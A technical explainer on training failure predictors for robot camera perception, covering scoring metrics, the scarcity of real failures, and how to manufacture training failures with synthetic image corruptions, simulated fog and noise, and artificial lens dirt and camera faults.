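# Training robot vision failure predictors on synthetic corruptions and simulated failures

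## Failure predictors and the shortage of real failures

Most robots that move among people and objects depend on cameras. Software called the perception module turns each image into an estimate that the robot can act on, such as a list of obstacles or the robot's own position. The module is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, and such networks make mistakes, often with high confidence. A failure predictor is a second model that runs beside the perception module and estimates whether the module, or the task that relies on it, is failing or about to fail. Researchers also call it a runtime monitor, a safety monitor or an introspection model.

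A warehouse delivery cart might have one forward-facing camera and an obstacle detector meant to draw a box around every person, pallet and trolley. If the detector misses a grey trolley in front of a grey wall, the route planner receives a list of obstacles without the trolley and may steer the cart straight at it.

A detector attaches a confidence score to each box it draws, so an object it misses has no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested the confidence of a driving system's laser-based detector as a warning signal and found it worse than guessing. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so have higher top scores. Developers therefore give the failure predictor either the raw image or the detector's internal activity. For example, *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) takes features from several layers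 of a camera-based detector and trains a small network on them to predict whether the frame contains a missed object.

An alarm is only useful if it triggers a fallback. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), lists the usual ones as a switch to a simpler controller, a handover to a human and an emergency stop. But a human may not react in time, a sudden stop on a motorway is itself dangerous, and a controller that works without learned vision is hard to build. The warehouse cart is an easier case because it can brake and wait. Some robots can also retry. In 40 real trials of a reel-packing task, *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures, and 13 of the 15 recoveries it triggered succeeded.

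### Unusual input, wrong output, failed task

"Failure" can mean several things here, and a predictor trained on one of them may be poor at predicting the others. If the warehouse switches to red emergency lighting, the image will be unlike anything in the detector's training set, but the detector may still find every obstacle. The detector can also miss an obstacle in ordinary light, as it did with the grey trolley.

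Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how well detecting unusual images catches an image classifier's errors. They simulated a perfect detector, one that rejects every unusual image and accepts every normal one, and counted the errors it caught. When "unusual" meant objects from unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because the classifier also made errors on normal images. It did worse when "unusual" meant brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated images, where it also rejected many correct outputs. In one example, a brightness change cut the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting every brightened image would have been wrong four times out of five.

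A wrong output does not necessarily make the task fail. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) consider a car that has stopped ahead. Because the tracker remembers objects from earlier frames, it loses the stopped car only after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and a crash requires five more misses. At 10 frames a second, that is 1.4 seconds of consecutive misses. They estimate the detector's miss rate at about 0.23. They also assume one stopped car every 500 metres, which means that only about 2 frames in 1,000 contain one, so the rate of hazardous misses is about 5 in 10,000. This estimate is conservative because it counts every miss of a stopped car as a crash.

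Tasks also fail for reasons other than perception. In *StopWatch* (2026), a study of robots that search for a named object, perception errors account for 69% of the failed runs. These errors include reporting a goal that was not in view and underestimating the distance to a visible goal.

What counts as a failure in the training labels depends on what the predictor is meant to predict. For the cart, a developer can label a frame as a failure because the lighting is new, the detector missed the trolley, or the cart hit the trolley. Keser and Knoll label missed objects, as do Yatbaz and colleagues. Work on robot arms more often labels whole runs as successes or failures.

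### Scoring a failure predictor

Suppose the cart records 10,000 frames, and a person checks every one and finds that the detector missed an object in 100 of them. The failure predictor's alarms are distributed as follows.

| | Detector missed an object | Detector output correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| No alarm | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

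Recall is the share of actual failures that the predictor flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, here 990 of 9,900, or 0.10. Plain accuracy is 0.899, lower than the 0.99 that a predictor would score by never flagging anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for the rarity of failures by averaging the accuracy on failures (0.80) and on successes (0.90). This predictor scores 0.85, and one that never flags anything scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

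These figures all depend on a threshold, which is the risk score at which the developer sets the predictor's alarm to sound. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random failure gets a higher risk score than a random success, with ties counting half, and guessing again gives 0.5. If the predictor in the table had only two scores, "alarm" and "no alarm", the failure would score higher in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs of one failure and one success, and tie in 26%, for an AUROC of 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. Finer scores break the ties and can raise or lower the AUROC.

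A predictor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold chosen for raising alarms. On KITTI, a set of driving images, Keser and Knoll's method had the highest AUROC for one detector, 0.91, but at the chosen threshold it missed 21% of the frames with errors, while two simpler methods missed 6%. Yatbaz and colleagues' predictor had an AUROC of 0.704, and to catch 95% of the frames with misses it had to flag 76% of the correct frames as well. High recall can also be misleading, since one of their baselines reached a recall of 0.98 by flagging 99% of the correct frames.

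The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, which is the share of frames in operation that are failures. In the table, the base rate is 1%, and about 1 alarm in 13 is real. If the base rate fell to 1 in 10,000 with the same recall and false alarm rate, only about 1 alarm in 1,250 would be real. At 10 frames a second, the cart would get a false alarm every second on average. Salvi and colleagues found a similar problem when they scored several predictors on hazardous misses only. The predictor with the largest safety gain also raised a needless alarm on 77% of the frames.

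### An early predictor on a drone

In *Introspective Perception*, an early and influential demonstration, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) flew a small drone through dense forest. Its perception module estimated depth from a single forward camera. A planner then compared 78 candidate five-metre paths with the resulting map and picked one that looked free of trees.

The failure predictor's inputs were the current camera image and optical flow, a measure of how each part of the image moves between consecutive frames. It did not use the depth map. One neural network processed the image and another processed the optical flow, and a simple classifier turned their combined features into a failure score between 0 and 1.

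The labels came from a second sensor, a stereo camera that the drone carried during data collection. A stereo camera measures depth more reliably by comparing two views. The team ran both depth systems in parallel and treated the stereo result as the truth. Each frame's label was the fraction of candidate paths that the single-camera system had correctly judged to be free or blocked. This took no manual annotation, and it measured the errors that mattered to the planner rather than depth error itself. The team gathered 60,000 images in summer and winter, trained on 50,000 and held back 10,000 for testing. They kept continuous sequences together in the split so that near-copies of training frames would not appear in the test set.

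To test the predictor, they discarded the images it rated least reliable and measured the depth error on the rest. It did better than both chance and the depth system's own uncertainty estimate for three different depth systems. In flight, a score above 0.5 triggered an emergency manoeuvre in which the drone moved sideways or up and down without rotating, for three seconds at a time, until the score improved. With these manoeuvres, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in, clearly further than without them.

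The flight result is good evidence that the predictor and the manoeuvre work as a pair, but it does not measure the predictor's recall or false alarm rate in the air, because the team had no ground truth during the test flights. They could only inspect the alarms afterwards, and found plausible causes such as overexposed images, fast rotations and open ground that the training data lacked.

Daftry and colleagues did not need to create failures artificially, because single-camera depth estimates are often wrong, every frame had a graded label, and a stereo camera provided the ground truth automatically. Later work extended this approach by having robots label their own perception errors during operation, as in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023). Real failures are much harder to collect when the perception module rarely fails.

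### How scarce failures are

Say the cart's detector misses an important obstacle in one frame out of 10,000. To collect 1,000 failures, the developer needs 10 million frames. At 10 frames a second, that is about 278 hours of driving. This is expensive but feasible, at least for a company with a few carts.

Those 1,000 frames contain far fewer than 1,000 separate failures. A detector that misses the grey trolley in one frame will probably miss it in the next, since the trolley, the wall and the light are all still there. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) makes this point about driving and builds a tracker around it. The chance of detecting an object depends mostly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so misses come in runs. If a typical miss lasts two seconds, it fills 20 frames, and the 278 hours contain about 50 separate events.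 Collecting 1,000 separate events would take about 5,600 hours.

Each particular cause of failure is rarer still. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) lists some causes of mobile robot collisions: surfaces without texture, very small objects, misjudged terrain, moving obstacles, and obstacles hidden behind others. If glass doors account for 1% of the cart's misses, those 5,600 hours yield ten examples of them. Collecting a thousand would take more than 60 years of non-stop driving. A person or a better sensor would still have to find the failures in the recordings, because the detector's output gives no sign of them.

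Rare events also make learning less efficient. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider a network trained on data of which only a share ρ is informative. Each training step estimates the direction in which to adjust the network. They show that the variance of this estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the uninformative data contributed exactly zero. If ρ is 1 in 10,000, the variance is at least 10,000 times higher. The proof assumes that normal data contribute nothing on average, which is not quite true for a failure predictor because it must also learn what success looks like. But failure predictors face the same practical problem. Liu and Feng note that most image research deals with imbalances of around 100 to 1, while the imbalance for safety-critical driving scenes can reach a million to one.

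How scarce failures are depends heavily on how failure is defined. Yatbaz and colleagues counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Under that rule, 3,040 of their training frames (13.5%) were failures, which is not scarce. The resulting predictor still had an AUROC of only 0.704, so having plenty of examples did not make the task easy. Failures become scarce when the definition covers only misses that could cause a crash, and the shortage is most severe where each example requires a whole robot run. Even then, not all of a failed run is usable. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) trains its alarm on successful and failed runs, but it counts the frames of a failed run as failures only from the point where the robot drops the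 object or falls behind the successful runs, and it leaves out the earlier frames.

Making a robot fail on purpose can work for a harmless task, but not for a cart that would have to hit people and shelves to produce its training data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes an earlier project in which a robot reset its own scene after each attempt and gathered about 2,000 runs in roughly two hours, though even that effort is hard to repeat for every new task. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that provoking failures often endangers the robot and its surroundings, and that the range of possible failures is too wide to cover this way.

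Römer and colleagues calibrate the predictor without failures, using only nominal data, meaning recordings of normal, successful operation. This brings back the problem that unusual inputs do not always lead to failure. They reduce it by raising an alarm only when the robot's observations are unusual and its planned actions are uncertain at the same time.

### Four ways to manufacture failures

The alternative is to produce failures artificially, and developers do this in four main ways:

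- They corrupt recorded images, adding noise, blur or fog to frames whose correct labels they already have.
- They imitate faults of the camera itself, such as dead pixels, dirt or water on the lens.
- They run the robot in a simulator, where they can stage any weather or collision and the software knows the true position of every object.
- They alter successful robot runs, as in *Guardian* (2025), whose developers wrote down correct plans for a robot arm and generated faulty versions of them.

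All four are cheaper and safer than 5,600 hours of driving. But a damaged image doesn't always cause a failure. If the cart's detector still finds the trolley through artificial fog, that frame is a success, so the developer has to run the detector and compare its output with the ground truth before labelling the frame.

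## Corrupting recorded images with noise, blur and weather

Corrupting recorded images takes the least effort of the four methods, since a short program can turn a frame the cart has already recorded into a new failure example. The frame's labels stay valid as long as the edit doesn't move the objects in it.

### Choosing which corruptions to apply

The choice of corruptions should start from where the robot drives, how fast, in what light and with which camera settings. The warehouse cart might drive at up to 2 metres a second through some dim aisles and past a loading door that lets in low sun. Those conditions suggest using motion blur, low-light noise and overexposure, and leaving out snow.

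The developer then uses the incident log to find which of these conditions cause trouble. For every emergency stop, collision and manual takeover, they look at the frames just before the event and note what is wrong with them. Suppose that of 40 incidents, 14 involve blur from a fast turn, 9 happened in dim aisles and 6 involve glare from the loading door. In the other 11, including the one with the grey trolley, the image looks fine, so there is no image damage to imitate and the developer needs another method.

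A log only covers failures that somebody noticed. It has no entry for a pallet that the vision system missed but the cart happened to avoid, or for a condition that has not come up yet. So the log is more useful for deciding how many examples of each corruption to make than for deciding which corruptions to leave out.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines an image classifier's robustness roughly as its average accuracy over a set of corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. The benchmark itself weights all corruptions equally. A developer with a log of the robot's operation can improve on this by weighting each corruption by how often it appears in the log.

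Describing each condition in physical units also helps. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) presents a toolkit for testing systems that work out a camera's position from its video while building a map. Users set fog by visibility in metres, rain in millimetres per hour, and motion blur by speed and exposure time. A speed and an exposure time can be matched to entries in an incident log, unlike a rating such as "severity 3 of 5".

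### The common corruptions and their extensions

Most work in this area builds on the 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich defined, in four families.

| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the random arrival of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured glass, a fast-moving camera, a rapid approach |
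| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, enlarged low-resolution images, lossy compression |

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 variants. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption within each level. For example, every image gets its own fog cloud.

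Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on these corruptions, because the benchmark measures how well a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. A developer has good reason to ignore that advice when training a failure predictor, but still needs to hold out some corruption types to test it. The benchmark includes four spare types that could be used for this: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

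Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and released them as a software package called imagecorruptions. They tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, and scored it by average precision, which rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it draws false boxes. Averaged across all corruptions and severities, the detector kept 50% of its clean-image score on everyday photographs but only 33% on street scenes, which contain many small objects. This is discouraging for driving, but it also means that corruption produces plenty of failures to learn from.

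How much an edit changes the pixels is a poor guide to how much it harms detection. Michaelis and colleagues found that the detector did slightly better on corruptions that changed the pixels more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness shift the whole image but preserve its local structure, while impulse noise changes few pixels but badly harms detection.

Most of the 15 corruptions also treat near and far objects alike, although the effects of real optics and weather vary with distance. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth of each pixel or a full 3D model of the scene. Its defocus blur keeps one distance sharp, its motion blur is stronger for near objects, and its fog thickens with distance.

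A depth camera or stereo pair can supply the depth. Otherwise, a neural network can estimate it from the single image. To test the use of estimated depth, Kar and colleagues made corrupted images from both true and estimated depth and ran the same vision model on each set. The model's errors on the two sets correlated at 0.79, so estimated depth is usable, though not reliable for every frame. Using depth adds little computing time. Their depth-aware defocus took 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 small images, compared with 0.54 seconds for the version that ignores depth.

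### Sensor noise

Let I be the value of a pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and Î its value after corruption. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for motion and depth estimation, give these formulas:

- Gaussian noise: Î = I + α · N(0, 1), where N(0, 1) is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution for every pixel.
- Shot noise: Î = Poisson(c · I) / c, where Poisson(m) is a random count with mean m.
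- Impulse noise: a fixed share p of the pixels turns fully black or fully white.

They use α = 0.115, c = 23 and p = 0.075. That α corresponds to a typical error of about 29 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Gaussian noise is equally strong everywhere in the image, while shot noise depends on brightness. Shot noise arises because light reaches the sensor in separate photons, and c can be read as the average number of photons that a white pixel collects. For a pixel of brightness I, the standard deviation is √(I/c). With c = 23, the standard deviation is 0.15 for a mid-grey pixel (I = 0.5), or 29% of its value, and 0.047 for a dark pixel (I = 0.05), or 93% of its value. This is why dim aisles are hard for a camera even when the whole picture looks acceptable.

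Real sensors produce both photon noise and Gaussian noise from the electronics, so Kar and colleagues combine the two. For low light, they darken the image before adding the noise. The variance of a pixel is then I/c + σ², where σ is the strength of the electronic noise. A developer can measure c and σ for the cart's own camera by recording a still scene many times, without image processing, and plotting each pixel's variance against its average brightness. The slope of the line is 1/c, and the line meets the vertical axis at σ².

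### Motion blur

A camera gathers light throughout its exposure, so a moving point leaves a streak. If v(x) is the distance and direction that the image content at pixel x moves during the exposure, the blurred pixel is the average along that path:

Î(x) = 1/(N + 1) · Σ I(x + (k/N) · v(x)), summed over k = 0, 1, …, N

Oei and colleagues estimate v from the video, while Hefny and colleagues calculate it from the camera's speed s in km/h and the exposure time e in milliseconds. The camera moves (s/3.6) · (e/1000) metres during the exposure, and each pixel's depth determines how far this movement shifts it.

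At 2 metres a second (7.2 km/h), the cart advances 4 centimetres during a 20-millisecond exposure. A point 300 pixels from the centre of the image smears over about 6 pixels if it is on a trolley 2 metres away, but only 0.6 pixels, too little to notice, if it is on a shelf 20 metres away. A flat motion blur would smear both by the same amount.

Hefny and colleagues assume that the camera moves straight ahead through a static scene. That is reasonable for a car on a motorway but not for a cart that turns on the spot. At 90 degrees a second, the cart rotates by 1.8 degrees during the exposure. With a focal length of 600 pixels, that shifts the centre of the image by about 19 pixels, however far away the objects are. The incidents in the log suggested blur in fast turns, so the developer should add a sideways blur. For pure rotation, applying the same blur across the whole image is nearly correct.

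### Fog

Fog does two things to light on its way to the camera. It scatters away part of the light from the object, and it adds light of its own, called airlight. The standard model, which Kar, Oei and Hefny and their colleagues all use, is

I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = exp(−β d)

Here J is the pixel's value in clear air, I is now its value in fog, A is the airlight, and d is the distance in metres. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The coefficient β sets the density of the fog.

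Suppose β is 0.02 per metre, the airlight is 200 on the 0 to 255 scale, and a dark object with a value of 60 is on a road with a value of 100. At 50 metres, t = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. The object becomes 60 × 0.37 + 200 × 0.63 ≈ 148, and the road next to it becomes about 163. Both are brighter, and the contrast between them has fallen from 40 to about 15. The airlight adds the same amount to both, so the contrast is always the original contrast times t.

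A fog overlay that ignores depth applies the same t to every pixel. Hendrycks and Dietterich's fog is broadly this type of overlay, with a random cloud texture drawn over the image. The table compares the model with a flat overlay that matches it at 50 metres.

| Distance | Transmission t | Object and road in fog | Contrast in fog | Contrast under the flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.82 | 85 and 118 | 33 | 15 |
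| 50 m | 0.37 | 148 and 163 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 181 and 186 | 5 | 15 |

The overlay makes near objects too hard to see and distant ones too easy. If a detector misses a person 10 metres away under the overlay, the frame enters the training set as a fog failure, even though real fog of that density would probably not cause the miss. The training set also lacks typical fog failures, in which near objects remain visible and distant ones vanish.

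The way a developer builds a corruption can change which module looks weak. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) ran two learned position trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, on corrupted versions of one driving sequence. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 settings with 2D image edits, but DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 settings with depth-aware and physically motivated corruptions. The two groups contained mostly different corruptions, so depth alone may not explain the reversal.

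Visibility in metres is easier to relate to a weather report than β, but toolkits convert it to β differently. Hefny and colleagues use β = 3.912/V, where V is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. Oei and colleagues use β = ln(20)/V, about 3.0/V, where V is the distance at which 5% remains. A visibility of 50 metres therefore means β = 0.078 in the first toolkit and 0.060 in the second. For an object 20 metres away, a contrast of 40 falls to about 8 in the first and 12 in the second. Developers who mix toolkits should compare values of β rather than visibility.

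### Video, stereo pairs and combined conditions

Corruptions designed for single photographs can look unrealistic on video. If the program picks a new frost pattern for every frame, the ice on the lens changes position about ten times a second. The detector may then miss an object in one frame and find it in the next, whereas natural misses tend to last for several frames in a row. A tracker that keeps objects in memory between frames would bridge most of these artificial misses. A failure predictor that takes several frames as input might also learn to recognise the flicker, which no real lens produces.

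Oei and colleagues chose how each corruption should vary over time and between the two cameras of a stereo pair. Frost changes smoothly over time on each camera but differs between left and right, since each lens freezes separately. A brightness change is the same for both cameras. Raindrops and snowflakes move through a 3D scene, and each camera sees them from its own position. The program generates new noise for every image, as a real sensor would.

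*DISPBENCH* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule for stereo pairs, applying the same corruption at the same severity to both images. This is fine for brightness, but artificial snowflakes should also appear in matching positions. In the paper's tests, noise increased errors the most. The stereo networks' average error in matching points between the two views rose from less than 10 pixels on clean images to about 100 under noise.

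Conditions also occur together, and their combined effect can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. In one of Hefny and colleagues' tests, the position error of a learned tracker rose by 23% in the heaviest rain, by 33% with the heaviest dirt on the lens, and by 243% with both at once. But for two other trackers, a cracked lens with dirt on it was about as bad as a cracked lens alone. If the incident log shows two conditions together, the developer should corrupt images with both at once.

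The edits should follow the order in which a camera produces an image: fog and rain first, then blur, then sensor noise, then compression. If noise is added before blur, a blur that averages seven pixels weakens it by a factor of about 2.6. The fog formula also weakens noise already in the recording, multiplying it by t, so distant parts of the image come out too clean. A real sensor adds noise after the light has passed through the fog, so the developer should add some back afterward.

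Hendrycks and Dietterich save their corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artifacts. If the clean training frames lack these artifacts, a failure predictor could use them to tell corrupted frames from clean ones. Saving every frame in the same way avoids this.

### Choosing the severity

Weak corruption produces hardly any failures, and very strong corruption produces only obvious ones. Suppose the developer takes 1,000 frames in which the cart's detector found every object and adds Gaussian noise at five strengths, with these made-up results:

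| Noise strength α | Frames with a missed object, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 38 |
| 0.08 | 240 |
| 0.11 | 610 |
| 0.20 | 985 |

At a noise level of 0.02, the developer gets only four failures from 1,000 runs of the detector. At 0.20, nearly every frame fails, so a predictor could be right 98.5% of the time by raising an alarm whenever the image is noisy. The useful range is about 0.08 to 0.11, where failures and successes are both common at the same noise level. To separate them, the predictor has to use a cue other than noise, such as a trolley's low contrast against the wall.

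Developers often use the five standard levels instead. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, consider level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, and use level 3 throughout. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of image classifiers, also leaves out level 5, because corruption that strong often hides the object. These frames still count as failures for a failure predictor, since the obstacle is there even when the image doesn't show it. But a simple check of sharpness or contrast would catch many of them, so they add little to the training set.

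Fixed levels are a problem because the same level does different amounts of damage depending on the corruption and the module. In *SwordBench*, one model's accuracy began to drop visibly at level 3 for Gaussian noise and at level 4 for shot noise. Thomas and colleagues found that an older position tracker, ORB-SLAM2, returned no usable result at any level they recorded of Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow, even level 1.

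Another approach is to match corruptions by SSIM, a measure of how similar the damaged image is to the original, which equals 1 for identical images. Oei and colleagues tune most corruptions to an SSIM of about 0.7 and noise to about 0.2. They showed 14 people weak, medium and strong versions of five corruptions, and in 87% of comparisons the participants judged the chosen strength the most reasonable. Corruptions matched this way look about equally strong to people but aren't equally hard for the module. Michaelis and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between SSIM and how well their detector held up.

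It is safer to measure the module directly, with a severity sweep:

1. Collect varied frames on which the module is correct.
2. Choose one physical parameter, such as exposure time or fog density, and a range somewhat wider than the robot will meet.
3. Corrupt every frame at eight or ten levels across the range, run the module and compare its output with the ground truth.
4. Plot the share of failures against the parameter and find where it climbs from roughly 10% to 90%.
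5. Take most of the training examples from that part of the range, and a few from either side so that the predictor also sees easy cases.

If the climb starts only at values the robot can never reach, such as blur that would occur only if the cart drove at 60 km/h, the corruption isn't a plausible cause of failure and the developer can drop it.

Even within the useful range, each frame needs its own label. On street scenes, the detector that Michaelis and colleagues tested scored 36.4 in clear air. In realistic synthetic fog, it scored 30.2 at β = 0.005, 25.1 at β = 0.01 and 18.7 at β = 0.02. Even at β = 0.02, the density in the worked example above, it still scored about half as high as in clear air.

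When each test is slow, as with a position tracker that must process a whole video, the developer can search for the failure point by repeatedly halving the range. Hefny and colleagues illustrate their version with fog visibility between 10 and 20 metres, where a position error above 1.5 metres counts as failure. The tracker fails at 10 metres and passes at 20, so the program tests it at 15 and then at 12. It passes both times, so the failure point lies between 10 and 12 metres.

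In a real run with night and fog combined, the error of the tracker ORB-SLAM3 rose from 0.3 metres to 28 metres when visibility fell from 24 metres to 21. The search found this jump in 8 trials, while a step-by-step sweep would have needed 37. The four fixed levels in the same study included visibilities of 50 and 20 metres but none in between, so they could not show how abrupt the change is.

Halving assumes that the module passes on one side of a single point and fails on the other, which isn't always true. In Thomas and colleagues' tests, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 112 metres in the lightest artificial rain to 88 metres in the heaviest. Running a coarse sweep first would reveal such cases.

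Near the failure point, the detector may find the trolley under one random draw of noise and miss it under the next. The developer can corrupt the frame ten times, with a new draw each time, and use the share of misses as a graded label, like the ones Daftry and colleagues gave their drone's frames.

### What image edits leave out

Editing a recorded image doesn't capture how a real change in conditions would affect the way the camera takes the picture. For example, Oei and colleagues brighten an image by adding 0.39 to every pixel, which turns everything above 0.61 pure white. In a brighter scene, a real camera with automatic exposure would shorten the exposure and keep much of that detail.

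In a dim aisle, the cart's camera might lengthen its exposure from 5 to 20 milliseconds, which restores the brightness but makes the motion blur four times as long. If it also amplifies the signal, the noise grows too. A developer who only darkens daytime frames gets images that this camera would rarely take. Darkening the frame, adding blur and noise, and then brightening it again imitates the camera more closely.

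Local light is harder to imitate, because darkening a daytime image of a street doesn't switch on headlights or street lamps, or remove daytime shadows. Thomas and colleagues list headlights and uneven lighting among the effects that simple brightness and contrast edits miss. Oei and colleagues note that coloured or moving lights require rendering the scene again instead of editing the finished image.

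Synthetic rain has the same problem, because the usual edits add streaks and haze but leave the road dry and without reflections. Michaelis and colleagues noticed that in a large collection of driving videos, images labeled "rainy" often show wet roads and no visible rain, so adding streaks alone would imitate them poorly. Synthetic snow, fog and darkness differ in how closely their effects on perception modules match those of the real conditions.

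People also behave differently in bad conditions. Pedestrians open umbrellas, put up hoods and hurry across the road, and drivers slow down and leave larger gaps. This changes the shapes a detector has to recognise and where they appear. Adding artificial snow to a clear-day recording doesn't change what people are wearing, how fast they walk or how fast the robot that filmed them was driving.

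## Simulating camera faults, dirt and water on the lens

A camera can also fail when the scene is ordinary. Mud on the warehouse cart's lens hides a trolley in any weather, and a loose cable can stop the images. Developers simulate these faults by editing recordings, as they do for fog or noise. They have to edit whole sequences, because mud can stay on the lens for hours and a frozen image looks wrong only when compared with the frames around it.

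Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, list how each component of a vehicle camera can fail. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, provide a toolkit with 41 programs for camera faults, plus others for radar and laser scanners. The table sorts the main faults by where they arise, and adds faults in the computer that runs the perception module.

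| Place | Faults | How to inject them | What makes them realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Dirt, drops, condensation, cracks, flare | Blend a picture of the fault into each frame | Soft-edged dirt that stays put while the scene moves |
| Image sensor | Dead pixels, banding, wrong exposure | Blacken pixels, overlay stripes, scale the brightness | The same pixels fail in every frame |
| Processing and transmission | Colour errors, compression, missing, frozen or late frames | Change the colours, cut off part of a frame, repeat or delay frames | The robot keeps moving while the image is out of date |
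| Computer | Bit errors | Overwrite numbers inside the running network | One fault can corrupt many numbers at once |

### Dirt, drops and cracks on the lens

Most tools blend dirt into the recorded frame. If I is the clean pixel, S is the colour of the dirt, and m is its opacity at that pixel, from 0 for clean glass to 1 for solid mud, the new pixel is

Î = (1 − m) · I + m · S

The tools differ mainly in how they draw dirt. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) models each dust grain as a bell-shaped dip in brightness with a random shape and depth. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a set of driving images with artificial dirt, water blur and scratches, divides each image into a 10 × 10 grid, places random patches in each cell and makes the patches stronger where the image is bright. Hefny and colleagues vary dirt by the number of particles, from 15 to 150, and cracks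 by the impact force, from 300 to 600 newtons.

Simulated dirt on the lens should have soft edges, because real dirt is too close for the camera to focus on. It should also stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it. Possenti and colleagues therefore generate one random pattern for a crack or deposit and keep it for a whole burst of consecutive faulty frames. For a cracked lens with condensation, they combine a fixed pattern with one that changes from frame to frame.

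When a spot stays in one place on the lens, the timing of the failures depends on the scene. If mud covers the left edge of the cart's image, the detector misses a trolley only while the trolley is behind the mud. The developer should keep the spot still within a recording but move it between recordings, so that the training set contains both harmless and harmful positions.

Water is harder to imitate. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, use this formula for drops on the lens:

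Î = (1 − L) · I + L · (t · I + (1 − t) · N)

Here L is 1 inside a drop or streak and 0 elsewhere, t is a random transparency, and N is zero-mean random noise that stands in for the distortion. With t = 0.7, a pixel value of 100 inside a drop becomes 70 on average, so the formula mainly darkens the image and makes it grainy. A real drop acts as a small lens that bends in light from other parts of the scene, and it can be brighter than the scene behind it. Drops also slide and merge, unlike mud, which usually dries where it lands.

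Flare, the row of bright spots that the sun or a lamp causes inside the lens, moves when the robot turns. Ceccarelli and Secci placed it at random in single images but left it out of their driving simulations, because there its position would have to change with the positions of the sun and the car.

### Real and generated lens dirt

The best-known collection of images with real lens dirt is part of WoodScape, a dataset from the wide-angle cameras around a car. In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) describe collecting such images by putting a random pattern of dirt on the lens, having someone drive the car for a while, and then repeating the process. The dirt is real, but the researchers applied it deliberately, so these are still manufactured failures.

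Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, audited the 5,000 of 76,448 images that are public. Only 39% of the pixels are clear and 30% are fully opaque, so the lenses are far dirtier than in normal use. The images come in sequences of seven or eight frames of the same scene, and the official split puts frames from the same sequence in both the training and test sets, which can inflate test scores.

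The audit also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones, and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones, often because annotators disagreed about how transparent the dirt was. Beránek and colleagues split the data by sequence and trained networks to label how dirty each pixel was. The best network labeled about 94% of pixels correctly. Leaving images with wrong or ambiguous labels out of training made little difference to accuracy.

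Collecting dirt this way is slow, and it never yields a clean copy of the same frame for comparison. Uřičář and colleagues therefore generated dirt with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their basic method has four steps:

1. A GAN turns a clean image into a dirty one. It also changes parts of the image that should have stayed clean.
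2. A second network marks where the dirt is.
3. A filter softens the edges of the marked area.
4. The program blends only the marked area into the original image, using the first formula above.

The marked area also serves as the label, so nobody has to outline the dirt by hand. The basic method handles mud better than water. The paper also proposes a second version, DirtyGAN, which generates the shape of the dirt separately and could animate moving drops.

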